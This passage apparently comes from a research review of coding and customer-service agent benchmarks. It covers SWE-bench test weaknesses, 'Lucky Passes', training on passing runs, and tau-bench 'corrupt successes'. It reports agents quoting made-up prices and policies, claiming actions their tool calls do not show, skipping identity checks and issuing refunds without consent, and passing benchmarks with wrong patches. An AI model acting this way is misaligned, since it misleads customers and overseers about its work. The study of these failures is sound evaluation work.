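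The votes on equivalence seem reliable, since they matched human judgments on 98 of 100 randomly chosen mutants. But the votes covered only mutants, so they didn't determine whether any agent's patch was right. The mutants also offer little protection against tests that are too strict. The model is instructed not to write a correct fix or a mere rearrangement of one, so it produces equivalent mutants only by accident. In the paper's printed example, the model described a change in behavior, but its code was the developer's fix without the comment. A mutant like that can't show whether a truly different solution would pass the tests.

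The drop in scores also depends on which model writes the tests. On a sample of 50 tasks, the average score fell by 19.40 points with tests by GPT-5 and by 15.93 with tests by the open-weight model GLM-4.7, although each set of tests exposed wrong patches in 31 tasks.

The undecided cases in the PatchDiff study are probably the best reason for caution. SWE-ABS also uses the developer's fix as its standard for correct behavior, but it has no category for patches whose correctness the issue leaves open. Some of the 2,184 patches probably belong in such a category, and the 25 Django patches arguably do. The two studies also examined different agents, which may account for part of the difference between 11% and 20%. Even at 11%, a score of about 60% includes more than six percentage points from incorrect patches.

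### The same method on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and cover several programming languages, and at the end of 2025 the best agent solved 45.89% of them. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 of these tasks and exposed at least one wrong patch in 97 (64.7%). Scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers conclude that a benchmark can be difficult for agents and still have weak tests.

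That conclusion is reasonable, but the 64.7% is not comparable with the 50.2% for SWE-bench Verified. The researchers chose the 150 tasks only from those that at least one agent had solved, whereas the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified include some with no passing patch to reject. They also report manually searching for overly strict tests only in SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found a much lower rate. Investigator agents found tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 4.1% of tasks, and human engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4%. The audit looked for broken tasks, and the reviewers examined only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. SWE-ABS, by contrast, counts a task if even one patch fails a new test, including when the tested case is rare in practice.

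### Where SWE-bench Verified stands in late 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It dropped the benchmark because correct patches could fail the tests and because models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training, not because wrong patches could pass. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In one task, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. As evidence of contamination, GPT-5.2 reproduced the developer's exact fix for one Django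 issue when given a short hint.

These false fails make the scores harder to correct. SWE-ABS can only lower a score, because it adds tests to the existing ones and re-examines only patches that passed. An agent whose score fell to 62.20% may also have submitted correct patches that failed the original tests.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which compared the benchmark's test results with human judgment. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing who had written them, and decided whether they would accept each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had adopted them all. METR therefore divided every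 acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the passing patches.

The rejection rate is not an estimate of false passes, because some patches were rejected only for the quality of their code, such as wordiness or a style that didn't match the project's. Others were rejected because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code. The agents had a single attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so later models may do better. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on tasks with frequent failures.

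OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, most often because of overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading instructions, or tests that checked too little. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of taking the tests from pull requests.

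## Coding agents that reach a working patch by a poor route

A better test suite can expose a wrong patch, but it can't reveal that an agent found a correct patch by guessing. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to count such runs on SWE-bench Verified, and classified 10.7% of passing runs as "Lucky Passes". Their measure has weaknesses, though, and some of the runs it flags contain no obvious fault.

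### How AgentLens scores a run

Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs in which eight models attempted 60 tasks using the same agent software, OpenHands. AgentLens first labels each action in a run as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing source files), verification (running tests or checking an edit) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done, so opening a file before any edit is exploration, but reopening a file that the agent has edited is verification. AgentLens assigns the labels by fixed rules, without a language model. To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labeled 200 actions, and its labels matched their consensus 93.8% of the time.

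The next step merges several passing runs of the same task into a prefix tree. Runs that begin with equivalent actions share a path, and the path branches where they diverge, so each route from the root to an end is one known solution. Two actions can be equivalent without being identical, for example if they read overlapping parts of the same file. The researchers required at least five passing runs per task, which 47 of the 60 tasks had. This left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 had passed. AgentLens compares each run with a tree that doesn't contain it and calculates a quality score from 0 to 100:

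q = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of the best-matching path that the run also contains, and alignment also considers the sequence of those actions. Stages compares the run's mix of the four labels with the reference, and order compares their succession. Coherence depends only on the run itself and falls when the agent moves backward, such as from verification to exploration, or blindly retries the same action. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and it adds 10 points to every passing run's score.

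Of the passing runs, 20.2% were Ideal (a score of at least 70), 69.1% were Solid (47 to below 70), and 10.7%, or 122 runs, were Lucky (below 47).

On one task from requests, a Python library for web requests, passing runs scored from 22 to 88. In the highest-scoring run, GPT-4o found the faulty call, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes in 11 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped after four steps without testing its edit and scored 33.

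The share of passing runs that were Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (one in 196) to 23.2% for GPT-4.1 (26 in 112). A high pass rate did not guarantee a low share. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of the time, but 18.7% of its passes were Lucky. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate, 34.9%, but its passing runs had the third-highest average quality. The quality ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved, so solving only easy tasks probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's rank.

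### Five mechanisms

AgentLens sorts the Lucky Passes into five groups with a decision tree, using signals such as length, repetition and overlap with the reference.

| Mechanism | Runs | Mean steps | Mean tokens | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 (34.4%) | 35.6 | 856,512 | The agent retries until something works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 (33.6%) | 12.1 | 162,024 | The agent fixes part of the problem and the tests miss the rest |
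| Minimal and unverified | 19 (15.6%) | 3.2 | 34,032 | The agent edits the code and stops without checking |
| Divergent but valid | 15 (12.3%) | 15.5 | 232,854 | The agent takes a legitimate route that the reference lacks |
| Excessive exploration | 5 (4.1%) | 50.4 | 1,377,226 | The agent keeps searching without focus |

Brute-force convergence and incomplete implementation account for 68% of the cases. In a brute-force run on matplotlib, GPT-5.2-Codex made the correct final edit, but it started in the wrong directory, reread files and repeated itself. AgentLens counted 12 of its 18 steps as wasted.

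If an incomplete implementation leaves out part of the fix, the patch is a false pass, like the wrong patches that PatchDiff and SWE-ABS exposed. But the decision tree assigns this label without examining what the patch does. These runs covered 16.7% of the reference on average, but a complete fix by an unusual route could also have low coverage. Sahoo and colleagues describe Lucky Passes in general as correct patches, which is hard to reconcile with a group labeled incomplete.

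The 19 minimal and unverified runs come closest to weak coincidental correctness, in which a lucky guess corrupts nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of them. But an agent may skip the tests because it has understood the code, and the log of a three-step run gives little evidence of whether it understood or guessed.

The other two groups are harder to call faulty. On a Django task, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, confirmed at step 43 that the tests passed, and then kept exploring for 57 more steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens, which wasted a lot of money but didn't harm the patch. A "divergent but valid" run on the documentation tool Sphinx reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix in 14 steps. It scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference. The researchers acknowledge that such scores partly reflect gaps in the reference. Without the "divergent but valid" group, the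 share of Lucky Passes is 9.4%.

### What a low score means

The cut-off of 47 has a weak basis. In a pilot with 278 runs on ten other tasks, the researchers found that a threshold of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones. They rounded it up and used it for a different problem, separating good passing runs from poor ones. The pilot threshold also came from a different score, which combines coverage, alignment, coherence and the timing of the four kinds of action, and gives no points for the outcome. A different cut-off would change the share of Lucky Passes. The annotators who checked the action labels did not check the tiers.

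Coverage, stages, order and alignment carry 65 of the quality score's 100 points, and all four measure how closely a run resembles earlier solutions. A passing run with perfect coherence gets 35 points from the other two terms, so it needs 12 more from resemblance to avoid the Lucky tier. Short runs are at a disadvantage because they can't cover much of a long reference.

This may explain why Lucky Passes were less wasteful than Ideal runs in several respects. Redundant steps occurred in 24.6% of Lucky Passes and 57.2% of Ideal runs, and cyclic patterns in 15.6% and 41.5%, respectively. Blind retries were about equally common in both, but when they occurred, they wasted 11.4 steps in Lucky Passes and 2.7 in Ideal runs.

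The reference solutions may be flawed. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one of the passing runs available for the tree was a Lucky Pass, and the tree can also include wrong patches that pass the tests. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the trees without Lucky Passes, the Lucky share rose slightly, from 8.3% to 9.2%. The comparison started from 8.3% instead of 10.7% because the rebuilt trees used a different selection of passing runs, so the choice of reference runs apparently matters more than removing the Lucky ones.

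In two passing runs on the requests task, the agent reportedly never edited the source code. One agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and the other spent 34 steps reading and searching. Neither should have passed, because the benchmark includes tests that fail on the unchanged code. Either AgentLens missed an edit or the recorded outcome is wrong. This task accounted for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, more than any other task.

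The 10.7% is therefore best read as the share of passing runs that look disorderly or unlike other solutions, not as a rate of faults. *ClawTrack* (2026), which evaluates more general agents, also describes a run that succeeded by a poor route. The agent received a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38, and it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer.

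### Whether a poor process is a fault

Agent developers have good reasons to grade only results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that tests requiring specific steps in a fixed order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks. Grading the path can penalize good work, as in the Sphinx run, where AgentLens marked down a careful repair for being unusual.

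Recovering from errors is also a skill. A programmer facing an unfamiliar bug forms a guess, tests it and goes back to the code when the test fails. AgentLens counts that return from verification to exploration as a step backward and lowers the coherence score, a penalty an agent would avoid by never testing its assumptions.

Research on ordinary programs offers some support for tolerating deviations. In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) ran ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines and changed one value once during each execution, either by adding 1 to an integer or by switching a true/false value. They did this at every possible moment for a set of inputs, which took 2,917,701 executions. The output was still fully correct in 67.76% of them. They call this correctness attraction.

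Their explanations are more useful here than the percentage, because the same correct output can come about in very different ways:

- Quicksort, a sorting method, picks one element as a "pivot" and divides the others around it. Changing the choice of pivot never spoiled the result, because any pivot works.
- When a disturbance ended one of quicksort's loops too early, the program made additional recursive calls and still sorted the list.
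- In MD5, which computes a short fingerprint of a text, a later operation discarded the digits that the disturbance had changed. A larger disturbance would have broken the output.

The new pivot is another valid route, and the additional calls are recovery. Only the MD5 case resembles coincidental correctness as testers understand it. An agent's passing run can likewise differ from the reference because the agent chose another good method, corrected a mistake or got lucky, and a score based on resemblance doesn't distinguish between these causes.

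The experiment also shows that tolerance has limits and depends on where a deviation occurs. In Quicksort, adding 1 at any of three places always ruined the output. On average across the ten programs, only 37% of executions survived a switched true/false value, compared with 66% for a changed integer. Similarly, an agent loses only a little time if it opens the wrong file, but it may not be able to recover a file it deletes by mistake.

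The main objection to grading only results comes from Sahoo and colleagues, who argue that agents that succeed by repeated trial and error may behave unpredictably where tests are expensive or actions are irreversible. In a benchmark, an agent works in a disposable copy of the project, so a failed attempt uses only tokens and time. But an agent that changes a live database correctly on its third try has already made two wrong changes to it. The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, or whether a Lucky Pass is less likely to succeed again.

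Repeated runs can reveal an agent that depends on luck without any judgment of its process, but they don't reveal damage along the way. Anthropic recommends measuring the probability that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts. At a success rate of 75% per attempt, the chance of three successes in a row is about 42%. Anthropic also advises developers to read transcripts regularly and says that grading them is often useful for coding agents, so its position is less strict than its advice about paths suggests.

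*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's process reveals anything about the quality of its work that the visible result and the cost don't. Agents wrote tests for known bugs, and a test appeared successful if it failed on the buggy code. The researchers then ran each test on code that neither the agents nor the judges had seen. A good test had to pass repeatedly after the real fix and still fail after an unrelated change. Of the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code as intended, only 28.8% met these conditions.

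LLM judges rated the 1,255 trajectories. The researchers measured how much the ratings helped to rank good tests above bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, improved the ranking by 0.050 over one based only on the visible result and cost. Four smaller judges gave no clear improvement. Simple counts, such as how often the agent read files or ran its test, captured most of the same information. With these counts included, the large judge added only 0.020, and the more cautious of two confidence intervals included zero. In this experiment, the agent's process gave a modest amount of information about hidden defects. All the judges were small by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones might extract more.

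Whether a poor process is a fault depends on what the task requires. A detour that the agent corrects is an inefficiency, which evaluators can report by counting steps and tokens. Failing to test an edit is a fault if the project requires testing or if a mistake would be hard to undo. SWE-bench Verified does not require agents to test their edits, so most Lucky Passes are only analogous to coincidental correctness.

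### Training on passing runs

The next model can also learn a poor route if developers train it on the run. The usual method is to have a strong model attempt many tasks, keep the runs that passed, and train a smaller model to imitate them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a standard paradigm for training agents. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, selects 40,820 runs by their task reward and describes them as "high-quality".

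A model trained on agent runs imitates each step, not just the final patch. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that when runs were selected by test results, 7.6% or 9.3% of those kept, depending on which model had produced them, had used all 100 permitted steps without finishing properly but happened to pass.

The same paper has some of the most direct evidence that such flaws carry over to the trained model. The researchers used the developers' fixes to help construct better training runs, without showing the fixes to the model being trained. They also checked that guided steps mentioned only files and facts the agent had already come across. When they removed this check, the trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, although every training run still ended in a passing patch. Their full method beat ordinary selection by up to 10.8 percentage points,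 but much of that gain came from additional tasks that the strong model couldn't solve unaided. With equal numbers of runs, the gain was 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, ranked the runs without changing them. They scored each run from its log alone, using criteria such as whether the agent's search narrowed and whether its actions matched its stated intentions. They then trained copies of the same model on different sets of 1,024 passing runs. The model solved 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on the highest-ranked runs, 24.8% after training on a random selection and 21.8% after training on the lowest-ranked. It solved 24.4% without this training, so the lowest-ranked runs appear to have made it slightly worse.

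That last difference amounts to 13 tasks out of 500, and the researchers trained each version only once. When they left one of the three main components out of the ranking, the result dropped to 23.0%, below random selection. Either that component is crucial or the results vary a lot by chance. The ordering from best to worst is more convincing than any single gap. Selecting the shortest runs gave 24.2%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the benefit. *SWE-Prime* (2026) reports a similar advantage, with training on a selected 10% of the passing runs working better than training on all of them. Its selection is also based on the quality of the patch and how representative the runs are, so the advantage can't be attributed to the process alone.

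Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, found that the number of runs mattered more than their quality in small training sets. Doubling the set from 500 to 1,000 runs reduced a model's error in predicting the text of other runs by almost 13%, while choosing the best runs instead of random ones made a difference of less than 1%. At 2,000 runs, the advantage of selection grew to 3.6% on test runs that Han had chosen using the same quality score, but there was practically no advantage on randomly chosen test runs. Han used prediction error because the 7-billion-parameter model was too weak to solve a useful number of tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how selection affects the pass rate.

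Selecting runs by test results also discards many steps that were not mistakes. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* examined 20 runs that had failed to solve their tasks and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes.

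## τ-bench: customer-service tasks completed against the rules

Customer-service agents, unlike the coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, usually work under written rules about what they must check, what they may change and which requests they must refuse. A run that breaks one of these rules is faulty even if the customer's booking ends up correct. Most of the evidence on such runs comes from τ-bench (short for "tool-agent-user") and its successors.

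### How τ-bench grades a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each one, a language model plays a customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The tools enforce some of the rules and return an error if, for example, a payment method isn't on the customer's profile. The agent alone must apply other rules, such as how many bags a customer can check for free.

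In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The benchmark calculates the score for such a run as

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the expected one, which here contains the return and no other change. The second is 1 if the agent's messages include the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64". Each factor is otherwise 0. The agent can look up records in any order and use any wording that includes the required text.

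Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that the policy would allow only one final database state. Comparing the agent's final database with that state could then replace human judgment, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises this approach for providing "unambiguous success criteria". Yao and colleagues noted, however, that a score of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without asking for the customer's confirmation.

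τ-bench also reports GPT-4o's results without the policy. Its success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its passes there probably required little more than common sense. On the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that only returns empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent had passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

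An agent that does nothing can pass some τ-bench tasks because some customers ask for things that the agent should refuse. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a task in which Sophia Taylor wants to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. She has no insurance, she booked more than 24 hours ago and the airline hasn't canceled the flight, so the policy doesn't allow a cancellation. It doesn't allow her to change the date either. The expected final database is therefore the same as the initial one. An agent that never answers leaves the database in that state, as does one that looks up the reservation, applies the rules and explains its refusal.

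Zhu and colleagues treat this mainly as a flaw in the tasks, which an agent should be able to solve only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. They found another shortcut in 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, where the required text is copied word for word from the database. An agent can pass these by printing the whole database.

The weakness that lets an agent pass without ever answering also lets an agent pass when it gets confused. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer named Raj Sanchez asked to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The agent opened three of his five reservations, but not the one he meant. It mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one and transferred him to a human colleague with this wrong information. The run passed because the policy didn't allow him to cancel the flight, so the expected database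 was unchanged. If he had been entitled to cancel, the same mistake would have made the run fail.

### Comparing what the agent read, said and did

Cao and colleagues work at Amadeus, a travel technology company. They call a run like this a "corrupt success", and they developed a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation to find such runs. It makes four comparisons:

- **Data faithfulness** compares what the tools returned with what the agent told the customer. An agent violates it by quoting a price that no tool returned.
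- **Policy faithfulness** compares the written policy with what the agent said about it. One agent invented a 48-hour period for free cancellation.
- **Policy compliance** compares the written policy with what the agent did, such as offering compensation to a customer who isn't eligible.
- **Execution consistency** compares the actions that the agent claimed to have taken with its actual tool calls.

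Two further conditions require the agent to respect the customer's stated wishes and to answer every direct question or explain why it can't. Each of the six conditions counts as 1 if the agent met it throughout the run and 0 otherwise. Cao and colleagues multiply the benchmark's score by all six numbers to get what they call the gated score, so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

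GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times. GPT-4.1 played the customers. GPT-5 also judged the transcripts, with access to the policy and the expected solution.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes with a violation | Pass^4 | Gated Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
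| Mistral, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. On the shop tasks, Mistral ranked above Kimi by the ordinary score but below it by the gated one.

Pass^4 measures consistency. Yao and colleagues introduced Pass^k, the chance of k successes in a row that Anthropic also recommends measuring. If an agent succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is

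C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The average over all tasks is the reported score. With four attempts and k = 4, the fraction is 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so Pass^4 is simply the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. The gated version also requires all four runs to be free of violations.

GPT-5 completed 87% of the shop tasks without a violation in at least one of four attempts, but only 24% in all four. It could evidently follow the rules in most of these tasks, but not reliably.

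### The 131 flagged airline runs

The judge flagged 131 of the roughly 300 successful airline runs. Cao and colleagues read all of them and confirmed 124. The kinds of violation differed between models:

| Share of each model's violations | GPT-5 (32 runs) | Kimi (36 runs) | Mistral (63 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| Policy faithfulness | 30% | 48% | 26% |
| Data faithfulness | 5% | 17% | 28% |
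| Execution consistency | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| Customer's wishes or questions | 11% | 2% | 6% |

GPT-5's most common error was doing something the policy didn't allow. Data errors were rarer. In one, a customer demanded compensation for a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human agent with a summary that described her as Gold. The task required no change to the database, GPT-5 made none, and the run passed. An agent who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

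Kimi mostly misstated the policy. It also told one customer that his connecting flight left at 5:00 PM, although the tool had returned 11:00 PM. It booked the right flights, so the six-hour error did not affect the score. In the same run, the customer asked for his refund on a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, and Kimi put the refund on his gift card without asking him. The expected solution happened to use that gift card.

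Mistral was the most likely to make up facts. It told one customer that an upgrade to economy would cost $69, and after he agreed, it charged him $209. The database still matched the expected result because $209 was the correct price, and the task didn't check for any text that could have revealed the wrong quote. Mistral also gave an original fare of $131, which was probably real, since the correct price of $209 is the new fare of $340 minus $131. Cao and colleagues say Mistral invented that fare because the record showed a payment of $161, but the payment probably included an extra charge.

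In these cases the error lasted until the end of the run, and the customers left with a wrong departure time or a wrong idea of what they had paid. If the information a customer receives is part of the product, these runs are false passes, like the Java test that never checked whether the membership was active. A better outcome check could catch them by comparing the agent's final messages with the data from the tools. The unapproved refund to the gift card is different because the final record was right, and only the earlier steps show that the agent hadn't asked.

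Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the accidental successes. In one run of Sophia Taylor's task, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change her ticket and offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy allows. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message contained the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking. The run passed because the database hadn't changed, and it would have failed if GPT-5 had completed the booking.

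Cao and colleagues identify three flaws here. The expected solution leaves out a legitimate alternative. The task's written criteria contradict the database comparison, since they require only that the old reservation remain unchanged. And the simulator can end a conversation before the agent carries out what the customer has just approved. When that happens, the agent appears to have broken a promise, which inflates the count of violations. This affected four of Mistral's 14 cases of execution inconsistency. GPT-5's run still counts as a confirmed corrupt success, because GPT-5 had earlier started transferring Sophia Taylor to a human agent after she had ruled that out.

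### How far to trust the percentages

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. If it tended to overlook its own kind of mistake, its figure of 27% would be too low. The reading of the 131 runs doesn't rule this out, and neither does a spot check of 150 other reported errors, of which the researchers confirmed 89%. Both covered only what GPT-5 had flagged, so they could reveal false alarms but not violations it had missed.

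The researchers automatically checked the judge's verdicts that an agent had taken unnecessary or forbidden actions. They counted a verdict as confirmed if the agent had taken any action that wasn't in the expected solution, and about 90% were confirmed. But the expected solutions are incomplete, as Sophia Taylor's task shows, so this check could also confirm a wrong verdict against a legitimate booking.

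The strictness of the gate matters more. GPT-5 met each of the six conditions in 84% to 99% of all its airline runs, yet 27% of the successful ones violated at least one condition. The gate treats charging $209 instead of $69 the same as transferring a customer without answering their question. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Developers have also since replaced all three models, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of agents, though the method for finding violations is likely to remain useful for longer.

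### Which violations should count

The choice of rules has an even greater effect in a Microsoft study, *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). It presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an agent's instructions and then judge whether each run follows them. For the airline, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order and combination of steps. The researchers applied it to 424 runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom domain.

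Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 58 runs with a perfect score, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). In one of these runs, the agent canceled two duplicate bookings as the customer had asked. AgentPex flagged four messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call. It also flagged the remark that the new itinerary "now makes more sense", because the rules forbid subjective comments, and reported that the agent hadn't looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations.

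Claude broke the rule against combining text with a tool call 449 times, out of 723 violations in total. Sharma and colleagues appear to report such violations in 128 of Claude's 140 runs. If so, only 12 runs were free of them, and at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have contained one. This one rule about message format, which rarely affects the customer, could then account for nearly all of the 83% figure.

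OpenAI's o4-mini never broke that rule. It also scored 80.6 out of 100 for following the prescribed order of steps, compared with Claude's 59.2. But it was the only one of the three models that skipped a required identity check before changing an account, which it did seven times. If the customer is genuine, the final database is still correct and nobody notices the skipped check, but an impostor would gain control of someone else's account. A developer who only counted violations would choose o4-mini over Claude, even though its fault is more dangerous.

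Sharma and colleagues distinguish degrees of severity in their scores, and they warn that developers will start to ignore a tool that reports every stylistic slip alongside serious breaches. They also note that AgentPex can penalize the same mistake twice when it extracts two overlapping rules. The more basic problem is that the instructions don't distinguish binding rules from advice. For example, the agent is supposed to use a calculator tool, but Claude sometimes did sums such as 248 + 259 = 507 in its reply. The answer is right, and whether skipping the calculator is a fault depends on how strictly the developer meant the rule.

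*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM, avoids much of this problem by counting only one kind of violation. It counts runs in which the agent changed the database without first looking up the information it needed to decide whether the change was allowed. In the main example, a customer says he booked a flight that morning and wants to cancel it. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels the flight without checking the booking date, and the result is correct because the customer told the truth.

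To find such cases, the researchers used a program that turns the written policy into code. For a cancellation, this code looks up the reservation and tests the conditions. They replayed the code for every change an agent had made and noted which lookups the code needed. They counted a near miss when the agent had made neither a needed lookup nor an equivalent one earlier in the run. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, with six models including Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2.5, near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the successful runs that changed the database.

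This is about as close as an agent can come to weak coincidental correctness. A tester can expose the fault by having the customer lie about the booking date, which plays the same role as the numeric password in the Django task. Changing what the customer says would not expose many of the other violations. For example, the remark about the itinerary would be harmless with any customer.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses the same idea but counts individual changes to the database instead of runs, which produces higher figures.

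| Study | What counts as a violation | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Any rule extracted from the instructions | Run with a perfect score (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 83% |
| Cao and colleagues | Any of six conditions | Successful run | 27–78% |
| *PolicyGuide* | Missing lookup before a change | Change in a successful run | 25% (airline), 48% (shop) |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Missing lookup before a change | Successful run with a change (airline) | 8–17% |

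The definitions don't explain all of the variation, because the studies also used different models and versions of the tasks. Still, quoting any of these rates as the share of flawed passes would be misleading without stating the rules used to count them. The lowest figure may be the most useful to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, since each case it counts is an action the agent took without knowing whether it was allowed.

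### Ambiguous rules and newer versions

All of these counts assume that the policy has one correct reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) tested this assumption with the same three models and found 15 ambiguities in the airline's policy, some of which affected seven of the 50 tasks. For example, one rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, while others allow a customer to upgrade to a higher cabin and to change flights in that cabin. The policy doesn't say whether a customer can upgrade and then change the flight.

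GPT-5 passed 32% of its attempts at the seven affected tasks and 65% of the rest, while the gap for Kimi and Mistral was about five points. Cao concludes that the score partly depends on whether an agent interprets the policy as the benchmark's designers did. Checking the process doesn't solve this, because the judge also has to choose an interpretation. Some of the 131 verdicts, especially those on policy compliance, may therefore be disputable. The shop's policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected a task, because its tools reject a second change to the same order.

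*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, repairs invalid tasks (six of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 shop tasks) and fixes a defect in the scoring.

The official revisions have changed the grading only a little. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), version 1.0.0 of τ²-bench, released in March 2026, still grades airline tasks by the final database and the required text. For retail tasks, a language model now also checks written statements about what the agent should have done. This check nominally applies to 112 tasks, but 72 of them have no statements to check.

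A further revision, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified. The designers edited the customers' instructions or the expected actions but did not change the policy. As a result, the expected action in one task is now to allow an upgrade followed by a flight change, while in another it is to refuse the same request under the same clause. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that three LLM judges rated the expected behavior in τ³-bench fully consistent with the policy for the airline and 96% consistent for the shop. This is compatible with Cao's finding, because an expected action can agree with an ambiguous policy and still be only one of two acceptable answers.

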